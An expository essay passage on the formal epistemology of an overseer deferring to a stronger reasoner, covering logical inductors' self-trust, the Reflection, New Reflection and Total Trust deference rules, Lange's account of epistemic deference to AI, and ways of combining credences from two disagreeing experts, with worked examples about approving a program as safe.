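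For L, the left side is about 0, because L is false whenever W is positive. The theorem therefore requires the inductor to expect W to be about 0, which means it expects the later price to exceed 0.5 by little, if at all, relative to δ. So the inductor can disagree with its later self about L. It gives L a very low probability if it supposes that its later credence is exactly 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 if it supposes only that its later credence is extremely close to 0.5.

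### What an overseer could do with this

The self-trust theorem gives logical inductors something close to the self-trust that the proof-based agents of 2013 lacked. Because those agents were restricted to proofs in their own theory, they couldn't approve their own later conclusions. A logical inductor expects its later credences to be reliable, and this creates no contradiction. An overseer might naturally check whether a reasoner is a logical inductor and, if it is, accept its credences.

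However, the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor remains an inductor after any changes to its prices on finitely many days. It could price every sentence at 0 on day 23, or price "this program is safe" at 0.97 for the first billion days for no reason. So an overseer can't establish from any finite record of prices that a reasoner is an inductor, and knowing that it is one wouldn't justify accepting today's price of 0.97.

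For the same reason, the criterion alone can't give a time by which an inductor will trust itself. Even for a single theorem, there is no computable bound on how long an inductor takes to become confident. If there were, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by running the inductor past the bound and checking its credence. An inductor's credence in an unprovable sentence stays below 1 in the limit, so it would eventually be too low for a theorem. But no program can decide provability in a theory like Peano arithmetic.

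The theorems also concern infinite sequences, while the overseer has one program to install. An inductor's credence that this program is safe eventually approaches 1 or 0 if the axioms prove or disprove that it is safe, but so does the credence of a machine that only updates when it finds a proof. The algorithm also cannot focus its computation on the question the overseer cares about.

It couldn't answer that question in practice anyway. To test one list of candidate prices, the algorithm as described checks every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. With 300 sentences, there are about 2 × 10^90 assignments, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The algorithm may also have to test a huge number of lists each day. Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which has been useful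 as an ideal even though no computer can carry it out.

### The limit of an inductor is not an inductor

The beliefs an inductor approaches after unlimited thought, its limiting prices, are coherent. They assign 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence the axioms refute. But a market that posted these prices from the first day would fail the logical induction criterion, even if we ignore that no program could compute them. This is surprising if later beliefs are better, because one would then expect the limiting beliefs to be the best of all.

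A simple example shows why. For each day n, a trader picks a false sentence that the deductive process won't refute until after day n, and buys n shares of it. The shares cost nothing, so the trader can't lose money. But on day n the sentence is still true in some plausible world, where the shares are worth n dollars. The trader's plausible worth therefore has no upper limit, even though its shares never pay out.

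This is less worrying than it sounds, because the market's only fault is that its prices reflect facts the deductive process has not yet output, and the trader profits only in worlds that are in fact impossible. The self-trust theorem compares one inductor's beliefs on two different days, so it doesn't depend on whether the limit passes the test.

One could also weaken the criterion to allow constant prices, though these could suit only the one theory they were made for. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat and a colleague found that the weaker criterion is equivalent to the original, perhaps with some extra technical conditions, for procedures that must succeed with every deductive process, as the algorithm does.

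The result matters for an overseer who wants to use the criterion as a test. If the overseer values bets by what the overseer has proved so far, a much stronger reasoner might fail the test because it already knows the answers.

### From one's later self to another inductor

The overseer wants to trust another reasoner, not a later self. Suppose both are logical inductors, and write P for the overseer's prices and Q for the reasoner's. The overseer would like to have

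Pₙ(φₙ | Qₙ(φₙ) > p) ≳ p.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't prove this, and it is false without further assumptions. For example, one inductor could learn from Peano arithmetic plus Goodstein's theorem, and the other from Peano arithmetic plus the theorem's negation. Each is a good inductor for its own axioms, but their credences in Goodstein's theorem approach 1 and 0 respectively, and neither has any reason to defer to the other.

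The trader from the π example can't make P and Q agree either. In that example, it repaid its debt of 90 cents by selling φ at the later price of 91 cents, which worked because both prices belonged to the same market. If Q's price for φ is 91 cents but P's is still 10 cents, the trader owes 90 cents in the overseer's market and can raise only 10 cents there.

The overseer therefore has to assume several more things. First, the two must agree on the facts. They will, even with different axioms, if both theories are consistent and include Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic settles each claim. It settles claims about memory errors on inputs of bounded size, but not Goodstein's theorem.

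Second, traders in the overseer's market must be able to read the reasoner's prices in time to use them. The traders can't compute these prices themselves if Q is an inductor that withstands the same class of traders. A trader that could compute Q's price for a liar-type sentence could determine in advance whether to buy or sell, then place a fixed order, which is trivially continuous, and make money every time. A stronger reasoner would therefore have to announce its prices. The algorithm works for other classes of traders, so one could presumably build an overseer whose traders read the announcements.

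Third, the overseer needs to learn whether earlier claims are true before later ones come due. Suppose a billion claims all depend on whether one unknown digit of π is even. A credence of 50% in each is right, but the claims will turn out either all true or all false, so the reasoner will look badly calibrated either way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's average error goes to zero on any efficiently chosen selection of claims if a fast program can determine whether each selected claim is true before the next one comes due.

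These assumptions already give a weak kind of deference. If Q's price is above p for infinitely many claims, spaced out so that each answer arrives in time, then in the long run the average of Q's prices for these claims matches the fraction that are true. The average of P's prices matches it too, so the overseer's credences in these claims must average at least p.

This is weaker than self-trust, which applies to each sufficiently late claim and not just to an average. To defer claim by claim, the overseer can use another of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems, which covers any sequence of probabilities that the overseer's traders can read. If these probabilities show no bias on any selection of claims that such traders could make while leaving enough time for answers to arrive, the overseer's own credences approach them. The probabilities can come from any source, so they could be the reasoner's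 announced prices.

But being an inductor doesn't guarantee that the reasoner's prices are unbiased in this sense. An inductor guards against the selections that traders in its own market can make, but the overseer's traders may know something those traders don't. For example, the overseer may know that one compiler introduces errors that the reasoner has never heard of. Far fewer than 97% of the programs built with that compiler and priced at 0.97 by the reasoner may be safe, so the overseer shouldn't defer on them. The overseer must therefore also assume that the reasoner can use everything the overseer knows. Garrabrant and colleagues don't combine these results into a theorem about two inductors.

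The assumption about answers is the hardest to meet for memory errors, because the overseer learns whether a program has such an error only if someone finds an input that makes it fail or proves that no such input exists. Most programs may go for years without either, but the overseer has to decide about the current program now.

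## Choosing a rule for deferring to another reasoner

The overseer has to decide about one program today and may not know whether the reasoner is anything like a logical inductor. A deference rule applies more widely, because the expert can be a person, a machine, or anything else that assigns probabilities. The rule specifies how the overseer's credences should depend on the expert's. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) compare three such rules in *Deference Done Better*: Reflection, a repaired version called New Reflection, and their own proposal, Total Trust. They want a rule that still works when the expert is modest, meaning that it isn't certain its own credences are the expert ones.

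### Experts who doubt themselves

Dorst and colleagues describe such cases with frames. A frame lists the possible worlds and the credences the expert has at each one. One of their frames has two worlds, a and b. The expert's credences in a and b are 0.7 and 0.3 at world a, and 0.4 and 0.6 at world b.

Suppose a company has two versions of a model, A and B, and one is better at judging code. "The expert" means whichever version that is. Version A gives a 70% probability that A is the better judge, and version B gives a 60% probability that B is.

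| World | The expert | Its credence in a | Its credence in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: A is the better judge | A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| b: B is the better judge | B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The expert is modest in both worlds. In world a, for example, version A is the expert but thinks there is a 30% chance that B is.

Modesty need not be a defect. In *Evidence*, Dorst imagines two colleagues who look at the same two spoons and disagree about which is longer. A colleague who was certain of having judged the evidence correctly would have to dismiss the other's opinion as a mistake, and so could never learn from the disagreement.

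### Why Reflection excludes modest experts

Write P for the overseer's credences and Q for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. Reflection says that, for every statement S and every set of credences q that the expert might have,

P(S | Q = q) = q(S).

Suppose the overseer learns that the expert's credences are 0.7 in a and 0.3 in b. The expert has these credences only in world a, so the overseer is certain of a. But Reflection requires the overseer to be 70% confident of a.

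Other numbers lead to the same conflict. Conditional on Q = q, the overseer is certain that Q = q, so Reflection requires q to give probability 1 to "Q = q". An expert with those credences is then certain that they are the expert ones. An overseer can therefore follow Reflection only by giving probability 0 to the expert being modest. Van Fraassen's principle, in which the expert is one's later self, has the same limitation.

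An overseer usually learns one of the expert's credences, such as 97%, and not everything the expert believes. Gallow (2023), in *Local and global deference*, proves that matching single credences is almost equivalent to matching all of them at once. A rule that matches single credences allows a modest expert only in a family of contrived cases, which Haim Gaifman discovered. In the simplest, three candidates are arranged in a circle, and each gives a 50% chance to being the expert itself and 50% to the next one being the expert. An overseer who considers all three equally likely can match the expert's credence in each statement taken separately, but not its credences as a whole. If an irrelevant fair coin toss is added to the description, the overseer can no longer match the expert's credence in every statement.

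### New Reflection and the anti-expert

Ned Hall, David Lewis and others have defended a natural repair. On learning that the expert's credences are q, the overseer knows something that a modest expert doesn't know, namely that those credences are the expert ones. The overseer should therefore adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning this too:

P(S | Q = q) = q(S | Q = q).

This removes the conflict. If version A learned that it was the better judge, it would be certain of *a*, and the overseer is also certain of *a*.

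The repaired rule permits too much, though, as Dorst and colleagues show with a frame whose rows are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Each version is now 80% confident that the other is the better judge. An overseer who is 50% confident of each world satisfies New Reflection, because either version would become certain of the truth on learning that it was the expert. But the overseer also knows that in either world the expert gives the truth a probability of only 20%.

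Suppose someone offers $1 for naming the better version and charges $1 for naming the wrong one. The expert would always name the wrong one and lose $1, while the overseer would break even on average by guessing. New Reflection allows this because it constrains what the overseer thinks of the expert's *corrected* credences but puts almost no constraint on the credences the expert actually has.

It doesn't help to require that the overseer's credence equal the average credence it expects the expert to have. In this frame, the expected credence in a is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which already matches the overseer's. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) makes the same point about a reasoner's later self. A reasoner that is 50% confident of a statement may expect no change on average, which is the martingale property. This property is weaker than self-trust,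 because the reasoner could still be sure that it will later work out the truth and then believe the opposite.

### Total Trust

Total Trust replaces exact credences with thresholds. For every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the overseer's expectation. X could be the number of memory errors in a program or the overseer's gain from installing it. A statement also counts as a quantity, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. So if the overseer learns that the expert is at least 97% confident that a program is safe, the overseer should be at least 97% confident too. The same holds for low estimates, with "at most" in place of "at least".

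An overseer who is 50% confident of each world can totally trust the expert in the first frame. If the overseer learns that the expert's credence in a is at least 0.7, the overseer becomes certain of a, so their credence is above 0.7. Learning that the expert's credence is at least 0.4 gives the overseer no new information, so their credence stays at 0.5, which is above 0.4.

Dorst explains why thresholds are safer than exact values. If an expert's credences track the truth, a statement is more likely to be true when the expert's credence in it is high. Learning that the credence is exactly 0.4 rules out the higher value of 0.7, so it is evidence against the statement. Even the expert would lower its credence on learning this. Learning that the credence is at least 0.4 should never count against the statement, because it rules out only lower values.

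Logical inductors' self-trust has the same threshold form, but the threshold is softened to handle liar-type sentences such as G. In the anti-expert frame, "A is the better judge" behaves like one of these sentences, since it is true only when the expert's credence in it is low, at 0.2. Total Trust has a sharp threshold and fails in that frame, because an overseer who learns that the expert's credence in a is at least 0.8 knows that a is false.

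The rule has to cover all quantities, not just statements. Dorst had conjectured that a threshold rule for statements, including conditional ones, would be enough to justify letting the expert decide. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson found a counterexample by computer. It has three worlds and a bet that the expert would accept in all of them:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
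| Payoff of the bet | 29 | −3 | −13 | |
| Overseer's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's credences in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Expert's credences in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expert's credences in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The overseer's credences obey the threshold rule for every statement, yet the overseer expects to lose 0.26 by letting the expert decide. Total Trust rules this out because the overseer already knows that the expert's estimate of the payoff is at least 0.30, so the overseer's estimate would also have to be at least 0.30.

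### Trusting estimates and trusting decisions

Dorst and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possible worlds, Total Trust is equivalent to a preference about decisions. The overseer follows the rule exactly when, for every decision, the overseer would rather let the expert choose than choose alone. (The expert has to choose by the overseer's payoffs, so the theorem doesn't cover experts with other aims.)

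To see why the preference requires Total Trust, suppose the overseer violates the rule by expecting some quantity X to be only 0.5 on learning that the expert's estimate of X is at least 0.8. The overseer can receive either X or a fixed payment just under 0.8. If the payment is close enough to 0.8, the expert picks X exactly when its estimate is at least 0.8. In those cases the overseer expects to receive 0.5, and in all others the overseer receives the payment. The overseer would therefore expect to do better by always taking the payment than by letting the expert choose.

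The other direction is less obvious. Suppose the overseer follows Total Trust but expects a higher payoff from always choosing a particular option than from letting the expert choose. The option's gain is its payoff minus the payoff of the expert's choice.

1. Some possible expert must also expect a positive gain. If the overseer were sure that the expert's estimate of the gain was zero or less, Total Trust would require the overseer's estimate to be zero or less too.
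2. Among all the options and all the credences the expert might have, pick the combination with the largest expected gain, and call that gain g.
3. An expert who expects this option to gain g must consider it the best option, because a better one would have an even larger expected gain.
4. So whenever the expert's estimate of the gain is g, the expert chooses this very option. Always choosing the option then yields exactly what letting the expert choose would yield, and the gain is zero.
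5. Total Trust requires the overseer to expect a gain of at least g on learning that the expert does. But the overseer knows that the gain would then be zero, which is a contradiction.

(This leaves out ties between options, which take more work.)

### Trust and accuracy

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if people always minimize their expected error by reporting their actual estimate. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error doesn't, because a person who is 70% confident of rain expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

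An overseer that trusts the expert's decisions must also expect the expert to be more accurate, because choosing which estimate to report, with accuracy as the payoff, is itself a decision, and the expert would choose its own estimate. The converse holds only if the overseer expects the expert to be more accurate on every measure of accuracy. In the three-world example, Dorst and colleagues construct a measure that mainly rewards an estimate of the bet's payoff for having the correct sign. On this measure, the overseer expects a penalty of 1.082 for its own estimate and 1.107 for the expert's.

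A lower expected squared error alone proves much less. In another of their examples, the overseer expects the expert to have a lower squared error on every quantity, but is also sure that the expert's credence in a certain statement is at least 0.4, while the overseer's own credence is 0.2.

*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a shorter proof that shows why accuracy and decisions are connected. The proof uses a measure, due to Jason Konek, that penalizes a reasoner for each losing bet it would accept and each winning bet it would reject. In a comparison of two reasoners, the bets on which they agree cancel out. Under Total Trust, the overseer expects the expert to be right on average about the remaining bets, both those the expert would accept and those it would reject.

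### What the expert has to be like

Some experts cannot deserve Total Trust from anyone. Dorst and colleagues prove that an overseer follows the rule exactly when two conditions hold. The overseer's credences must be a weighted average of the sets of credences that the expert might have. Each possible version of the expert must also have credences that are a weighted average of those it would have on learning that it was the actual expert and those of the other versions it considers possible.

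The first frame meets the condition. Version A's credence in *a* is 0.7, which lies between version B's credence of 0.4 and the credence of 1 that A would have on learning that it was the expert. B's 0.4 lies between A's 0.7 and the credence of 0 that B would have on learning that it was the expert. The anti-expert frame fails the condition, because A's credence would have to lie between 0.8 and 1 but is 0.2.

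The overseer's credence in a must also lie between 0.4 and 0.7. An overseer 80% confident of a would want to pay 0.75 for a bet that pays 1 if a is true, but the expert would decline the bet in both worlds.

With more candidates, trust can depend on small differences in their credences. Suppose versions A, B and C each give themselves a 1/2 chance of being the expert, and A and C divide the rest equally between the other two. If B gives 5/16 to A and 3/16 to C, an overseer who considers all three equally likely can totally trust the expert. If B gives 6/16 to A and 2/16 to C, nobody can. In that second case, only B would accept a bet that gains 5 if A is the expert, loses 1 if B is, and loses 10 if C is. The expert would therefore accept the bet only if the expert is B, in which case the bet is sure to lose.

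An overseer is unlikely to know a reasoner's credences well enough to check this condition, but can more easily ask about one of its consequences, which is that an expert who is certain of a claim must also be certain that the expert credence in that claim is 1. A reasoner would therefore fail the condition if it called a program certainly safe but doubted that the evidence justified certainty.

### Trust on a single subject

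Most experts deserve trust only on some subjects. For an expert with no self-doubt, trust and Reflection are equivalent when they cover every subject, but trust on a single subject is still weaker than Reflection.

*Local Trust* illustrates this with Alice, a weather forecaster. In a version with slightly different numbers, the overseer believes the following about Alice's forecasts for tomorrow.

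| Alice's credence in rain | Chance that she has this credence | Chance of rain if she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

Before hearing from Alice, the overseer's credence in rain is 0.08 + 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.40. Reflection fails because the overseer would be only 70% confident after learning that Alice's credence is exactly 0.75. But after learning that her credence is *at least* 0.75, the overseer would be (0.08 + 0.28) / 0.48 = 75% confident, which just meets the threshold. The overseer's confidence would meet the other thresholds too, so the overseer totally trusts Alice about rain.

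Now consider a bet that costs 0.72 and pays 1 if it rains.

- An overseer who decides alone declines, because 0.40 is less than 0.72, and gains 0.
- If the overseer delegates the decision, Alice accepts when her credence is 1 or 0.75. The expected gain is 0.08 × 0.28 − 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.0144.
- If the overseer hears Alice's credence first and then decides, the overseer accepts only when it is 1. The expected gain is 0.08 × 0.28 = 0.0224.

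Delegating to Alice is at least as good as deciding alone, whatever the bet's price, but deciding after hearing her forecast is at least as good as delegating. An overseer who followed Reflection would adopt Alice's forecast, so delegating and deciding after hearing it would be equally good.

The overseer's trust in Alice covers bets on rain but not bets that also depend on what Alice thinks. Suppose the same bet only applies if her credence is exactly 0.75. If Alice knows her own credence, she expects to gain 0.03 when the bet applies, while the overseer expects to lose 0.02, so the overseer wouldn't let her make this decision.

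An expert can be badly calibrated and still deserve this kind of trust. *Local Trust* mentions a forecaster whose credence in rain is always 0.6 or 0.4. It always rains after a 0.6 and never after a 0.4. Anyone who starts with a 50% credence in rain should prefer this forecaster's decisions to their own, though treating a 0.6 as certainty of rain would be better still.

Dorst and colleagues prove that the link with accuracy also holds for a single quantity. They leave open whether totally trusting an expert on one subject always justifies delegating every decision about that subject. This question matters because an overseer will rarely want to trust a reasoner about everything.

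### What the overseer must already believe

All three rules constrain the overseer's credences about the expert, but none supplies evidence for those credences. In the example with Alice, the result depends on the numbers in the table, which the rules don't provide. The equivalence with accuracy doesn't provide evidence either, because it concerns how accurate the overseer *expects* the expert to be, so an overseer who has been fooled by a charlatan may still satisfy Total Trust.

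Suppose the reasoner is 97% confident that a program has no memory errors. After hearing a credence of at least 97%, the overseer still sees a 10% chance that the reasoner is only guessing about code of this kind. The program has the usual 60% chance of being safe if the reasoner is guessing, and a 98% chance if it isn't. The overseer's credence that the program is safe should then be 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.942.

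This is below 0.97, so the overseer doesn't totally trust the reasoner, which is not irrational. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for installing a safe program and −20 for an unsafe one, installing the program has an expected payoff of 0.942 − 20 × 0.058 = −0.218. The overseer should not install it, even though the reasoner's opinion raised the overseer's credence from 60% to 94%.

An overseer who can do this calculation doesn't need a deference rule to reach a credence. Total Trust is more useful when the overseer must decide whether to delegate before hearing the expert's opinion, or has no time to work out a response to each opinion.

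The overseer also has to know whose credences count as the expert's. In the two-version example, the overseer can't infer from version A's 70% confidence in *a* that the expert is 70% confident, because A may not be the expert. The overseer can avoid this problem by letting "the expert" mean the particular reasoner it is consulting. Such an expert is modest only if it is unsure of its own credences, a much narrower kind of self-doubt. But the overseer then needs independent reason to think that this reasoner's credences track the truth.

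### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers of testimony disagree about what an overseer should do with its own reasons once it recognizes an authority. According to preemptionism, which Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, the authority's opinion replaces those reasons. On the total-evidence view, the authority's opinion is one more reason to weigh alongside them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies both views to AI systems and argues for the total-evidence view.

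The main argument for replacement is based on track records. Suppose the reasoner is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and the overseer about 80%, and that their errors are independent. They disagree on 23% of questions, and the reasoner is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. An overseer who always accepts the reasoner's answer is right 95% of the time, compared with 87.5% for one who overrules the reasoner in a random half of their disagreements.

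This assumes that the overseer can't tell which of the reasoner's answers are likely to be wrong. But an overseer can know this even about a better forecaster, as in Alice's case. The overseer expects Alice to be more accurate on every reasonable measure, yet does better still by treating her 0.75 as 0.70. Without such specific knowledge, adjusting the reasoner's figure is likely to make it worse. The overseer could also count the same evidence twice, for instance by raising the reasoner's 97% because the code has a safety check, when the reasoner has already taken that check into account.

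Lange adds objections about AI systems in particular. The reasoning of these systems is often opaque and they show few signs of hesitation, so people may wrongly assume that a system has already considered everything they know. A doctor who drops their own reasons for a diagnosis in favor of an unexplained output no longer has any reasons they understand. Experts who always defer may also lose the skill to notice when the system fails.

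Lange's own rule is to defer by default but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

The last condition applies when an overseer knows that a certain compiler introduces errors the reasoner does not know about, or has just watched the program crash. When none of the four conditions applies, the rule leads to much the same conduct as preemptionism. How much the two differ in practice therefore depends largely on how often the conditions apply. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet the standard for authority. Narrow medical-imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come closest.

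Some philosophers doubt that AI systems should be compared to human experts, and Boisseau (2026) argues against the comparison. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust whether or not it is an expert, and that it may be both an expert and a scientific instrument. The formal rules don't depend on whether an AI system is an expert, since Dorst and colleagues apply them even to objective chances, which have no beliefs or intentions.

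Lange's condition about conflicting authorities is harder to apply than the others. Under this condition, the overseer should reconsider when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, but it includes no formula for what to believe instead.

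## When two stronger reasoners disagree

Suppose the overseer asks two strong reasoners whether a program has memory errors. Reasoner A is 90% confident that it has none, and reasoner B is 60% confident. Before hearing from either, the overseer might have planned to adopt A's credence if they heard only from A, B's if they heard only from B, and an average if they heard from both. Gallow proved in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* (2018) that nobody with coherent credences can hold all three plans unless they are certain that the two reasoners will agree.

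### Why the plans conflict

Write S for the claim that the program is safe, A and B for the credences that the two reasoners will report, and P for the overseer's credences. The plans are:

- P(S | A = a) = a, for every a
- P(S | B = b) = b, for every b
- P(S | A = a, B = b) = αa + βb, where the weights α and β are fixed, positive and add up to 1.

The first two apply Reflection to a single claim. The proof has four steps.

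1. Suppose the overseer hears only that A reports a. The overseer's credence must then be a. It must also equal the average of the credences the overseer could reach after hearing from B as well, weighted by how likely each of B's reports is. Under the third plan, this average is αa + β × E(B | A = a), where the last term is the report the overseer expects from B. Since α and β add up to 1, it can equal a only if E(B | A = a) = a.
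2. With the roles reversed, the same argument gives E(A | B = b) = b. Each report must be the overseer's best estimate of the other.
3. Consider the product AB. When A reports a, B's report averages a, so the product averages a². Over all cases, then, E(AB) = E(A²). Starting from B's report instead gives E(AB) = E(B²).
4. The expected squared difference is E((A − B)²) = E(A²) − 2E(AB) + E(B²), which is now zero. A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if A and B are certain to be equal.

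The blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters* uses extreme reports to explain what goes wrong. If A reports 0.01, B has far more room to be above 0.01 than below it, so the overseer should expect a higher figure from B. Averaging would then pull the overseer above 0.01, contrary to the plan of deferring to A. (Total Trust leaves slightly more room, but an overseer who averages must still expect agreement whenever either reasoner gives the highest or lowest report possible.)

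Letting the weights vary with the reports doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the overseer knows that each reasoner will report either 0.9 or 0.6, and plans to adopt any figure on which they agree. If A reports 0.9, the overseer's credence has to average 0.9 over B's two possible reports. It is 0.9 if B agrees, so it must also be 0.9 if B reports 0.6. But by the same reasoning, if B reports 0.6, the overseer's credence must be 0.6 whatever A reports. The overseer would therefore need two different credences if A reported 0.9 and B reported 0.6, so the overseer must have ruled that pair out in advance.

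Gallow gives a version of this example with forecasts of 1/3 and 2/3, and concludes that the overseer should not defer to both reasoners individually. The overseer could defer to neither. In Gallow's example, an overseer who averages might respond to a lone forecast of 2/3 with a credence of 7/12. The overseer could also rank the two reasoners, so that A's opinion always overrides B's.

A third possibility is to drop the assumption that when both reasoners report the same figure, the overseer should adopt that figure too. This assumption is often wrong, though it may sound like the safest of all.

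### What the right answer depends on

Weatherson's *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) works through cases with marbles. An urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles. Someone secretly marks one of them, and two reasoners assess the claim that it is white. Reasoner A sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine others from the urn. Nine of the ten are white, so A's credence is 0.9. Reasoner B also sees a jar containing the marked marble, and reports 0.6. The overseer hears only the two credences, and would be right to adopt either one if it were the only one she heard. How she should respond to both together depends on how the two jars are related.

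| What the overseer knows about the evidence | Credence after reports of 0.9 and 0.6 |
|---|---|
| B's jar has the marked marble and nine newly drawn ones | 0.93 |
| B's jar is A's jar with six unmarked marbles redrawn | 0.89 |
| B's jar is A's jar with three unmarked marbles redrawn | 0.86 |
| One reasoner saw twice as many marbles, but the overseer doesn't know which | 0.90 |
| B saw all of A's marbles and ten more | 0.60 |

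The third row is the easiest to check. The number of white marbles fell from nine to six when only three marbles changed, so three white ones left and three black ones came in. The seven that stayed include the marked marble, and six of them are white, which gives 6/7, or 0.86.

In the first row, the combined credence is higher than either report. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so A's 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and B's 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1. The overseer started at even odds, so B's report is also evidence for white, though weaker than A's. Because the two jars are separate evidence, the odds multiply to 13.5 to 1, which is a credence of 0.93.

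In the fourth row, the overseer should adopt the more extreme report. Weatherson explains that a reasoner with a strong view probably has strong evidence, and that the other reasoner's view is most likely weaker because they haven't seen that evidence.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call the multiplying rule Upco and adapt it to other starting points. For two experts with separate evidence, to each of whom the overseer would defer alone, the rule is

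combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds) / the overseer's starting odds.

If the overseer starts at 0.6, B's report of 0.6 adds no evidence, and the overseer ends at 0.90. If the overseer starts at 0.8, B's report counts against the claim, and the overseer ends at 0.77.

Starting from even odds, two reports of 0.9 based on separate evidence give combined odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. With the earlier payoffs, the overseer needs odds better than 20 to 1 to install the program. One report gives odds of only 9 to 1, so neither would be enough by itself, but the two together would be if their evidence were separate.

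Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that ordinary averaging can be justified as a fair procedure for a group but not as a way of getting at the truth, and an overseer doesn't owe the reasoners fairness. They recommend multiplying opinions based on separate private information and taking a geometric average of opinions based on the same information. For two equally weighted reports, the geometric average is the square root of the product of their odds, so reports of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.79. When the evidence partly overlaps, Weatherson suggests averaging the two results, weighted by a guess at how much of the evidence is separate. If a third is separate, this gives 0.83, close to the exact 0.86 for the jar with three redrawn marbles.

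Two reasoners who have read the same code share the information that settles whether the program is safe, so they can differ only because at least one of them has failed to work out the answer. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a similar case, due to David Christensen, in which friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. The friends all have the same evidence, but if their mistakes are independent, each person's answer is a separate check and multiplying is appropriate. In another of Christensen's examples, two doctors work out a drug dose independently and are 97% and 96% confident of the same answer. Multiplying gives more than 99.8%, while averaging would make the first doctor less confident after learning that a colleague agreed.

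### Ways of serving both

Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend Gallow's theorem to every rule that sets the overseer's credence strictly between the two experts' reports when they differ and equal to their shared value when they agree. Their proof assumes that each expert has finitely many possible reports.

Wroński and Gyenis are also troubled that, under conditions like Gallow's, whether one expert can be trusted depends on what the other might say. In their example, a parent wants to know whether a child ate a cookie with peanut butter and jelly filling. One teacher, Dan, noticed only the cookie's color and will put the probability at 0.4 or 0.6. Another, Eve, noticed only its shape and will say 0.3 or 0.7. If the parent always compromises between their answers, the parent can't defer to Eve, because when she says 0.3, Dan's answer is certain to be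 higher and the compromise will be above 0.3. Yet the parent could defer to Eve if the other teacher's possible answers were 0.2 and 0.9. Wroński and Gyenis lean toward concluding that such conditions don't properly capture trust.

They then consider rules whose results can fall outside the range of the reports. One such rule, Upco, lets the parent defer to both Dan and Eve, but they also describe a pair of experts for which it fails. Expert A will say 0.7 or 0.8, and expert B will say 0.6 or 0.9. If A says 0.8, using Upco to combine that with either of B's answers gives more than 0.8, so the overseer can't defer to A.

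This objection applies only to the version of Upco that treats 0.5 as neutral, and nobody who deferred to these two experts could start at 0.5, since every possible report is higher. Suppose the overseer starts at 0.75, considers each expert's two answers equally likely, and divides by the starting odds. After A says 0.8, the overseer moves to 0.92 if B says 0.9 and to 0.67 if B says 0.6, so the overseer's expected credence before hearing B is exactly 0.8. The overseer can defer to the other reports in the same way. In general, the overseer can defer to both experts if their evidence is separate and the expected report from each equals the overseer's starting credence. The dependence that troubles Wroński and Gyenis therefore comes mostly from insisting on a compromise.

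Another option is imperfect trust, where the overseer only has to stay close to each report. In one of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, an overseer who averages with equal weights can defer exactly to A and stay within 0.002 of B, but A and B disagree only 4% of the time, and then by 0.1. Repeating Gallow's proof while allowing small errors shows that if an overseer who uses equal weights always stays within ε of each report heard alone, the expected squared difference between the reports is at most 2ε. For reasoners who typically differ by 0.3, ε must be at least 0.045. With an error that large, an overseer who hears a report of 0.97 could end up with a credence too low to justify installing the program.

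The last option uses Haim Gaifman's theory of higher-order probability, in which "the expert's probability for S is between x and y" is itself an event with a probability. Wroński and Gyenis add a second expert and have the overseer defer to each. This is consistent, but it puts hardly any limit on the overseer's credence after hearing both. In one example, S is true only in the third of six equally likely possibilities. Expert A has narrowed the possibilities to the third and fourth and reports 1/2, while expert B has narrowed them to the first three and reports 1/3. An overseer who hears both reports becomes certain of S. In another example, both experts report 0.8 and the overseer ends up at 0.5.

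These results are correct for the evidence described, although Wroński and Gyenis take them as a sign that the theory needs a further condition linking the experts. In the first example, the third possibility is the only one that neither expert has ruled out. A condition that excluded such results would have to concern how the experts' evidence is related, which the overseer also needs to know in the marble cases.

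### Asking several AI systems and averaging

Someone who averages the answers of several AI systems usually expects them to differ sometimes. By Gallow's theorem, if this person's credences are coherent, they can't also be willing to accept each system's answer on its own. Suppose an overseer consults systems A and B about whether to install a program and gives them equal weight. If A reports 97% and the overseer expects B to report about 90%, the overseer's credence should already be 93.5% before B answers, which is too low to install the program. If the overseer would have installed it on A's answer alone, that policy conflicts with the policy of averaging.

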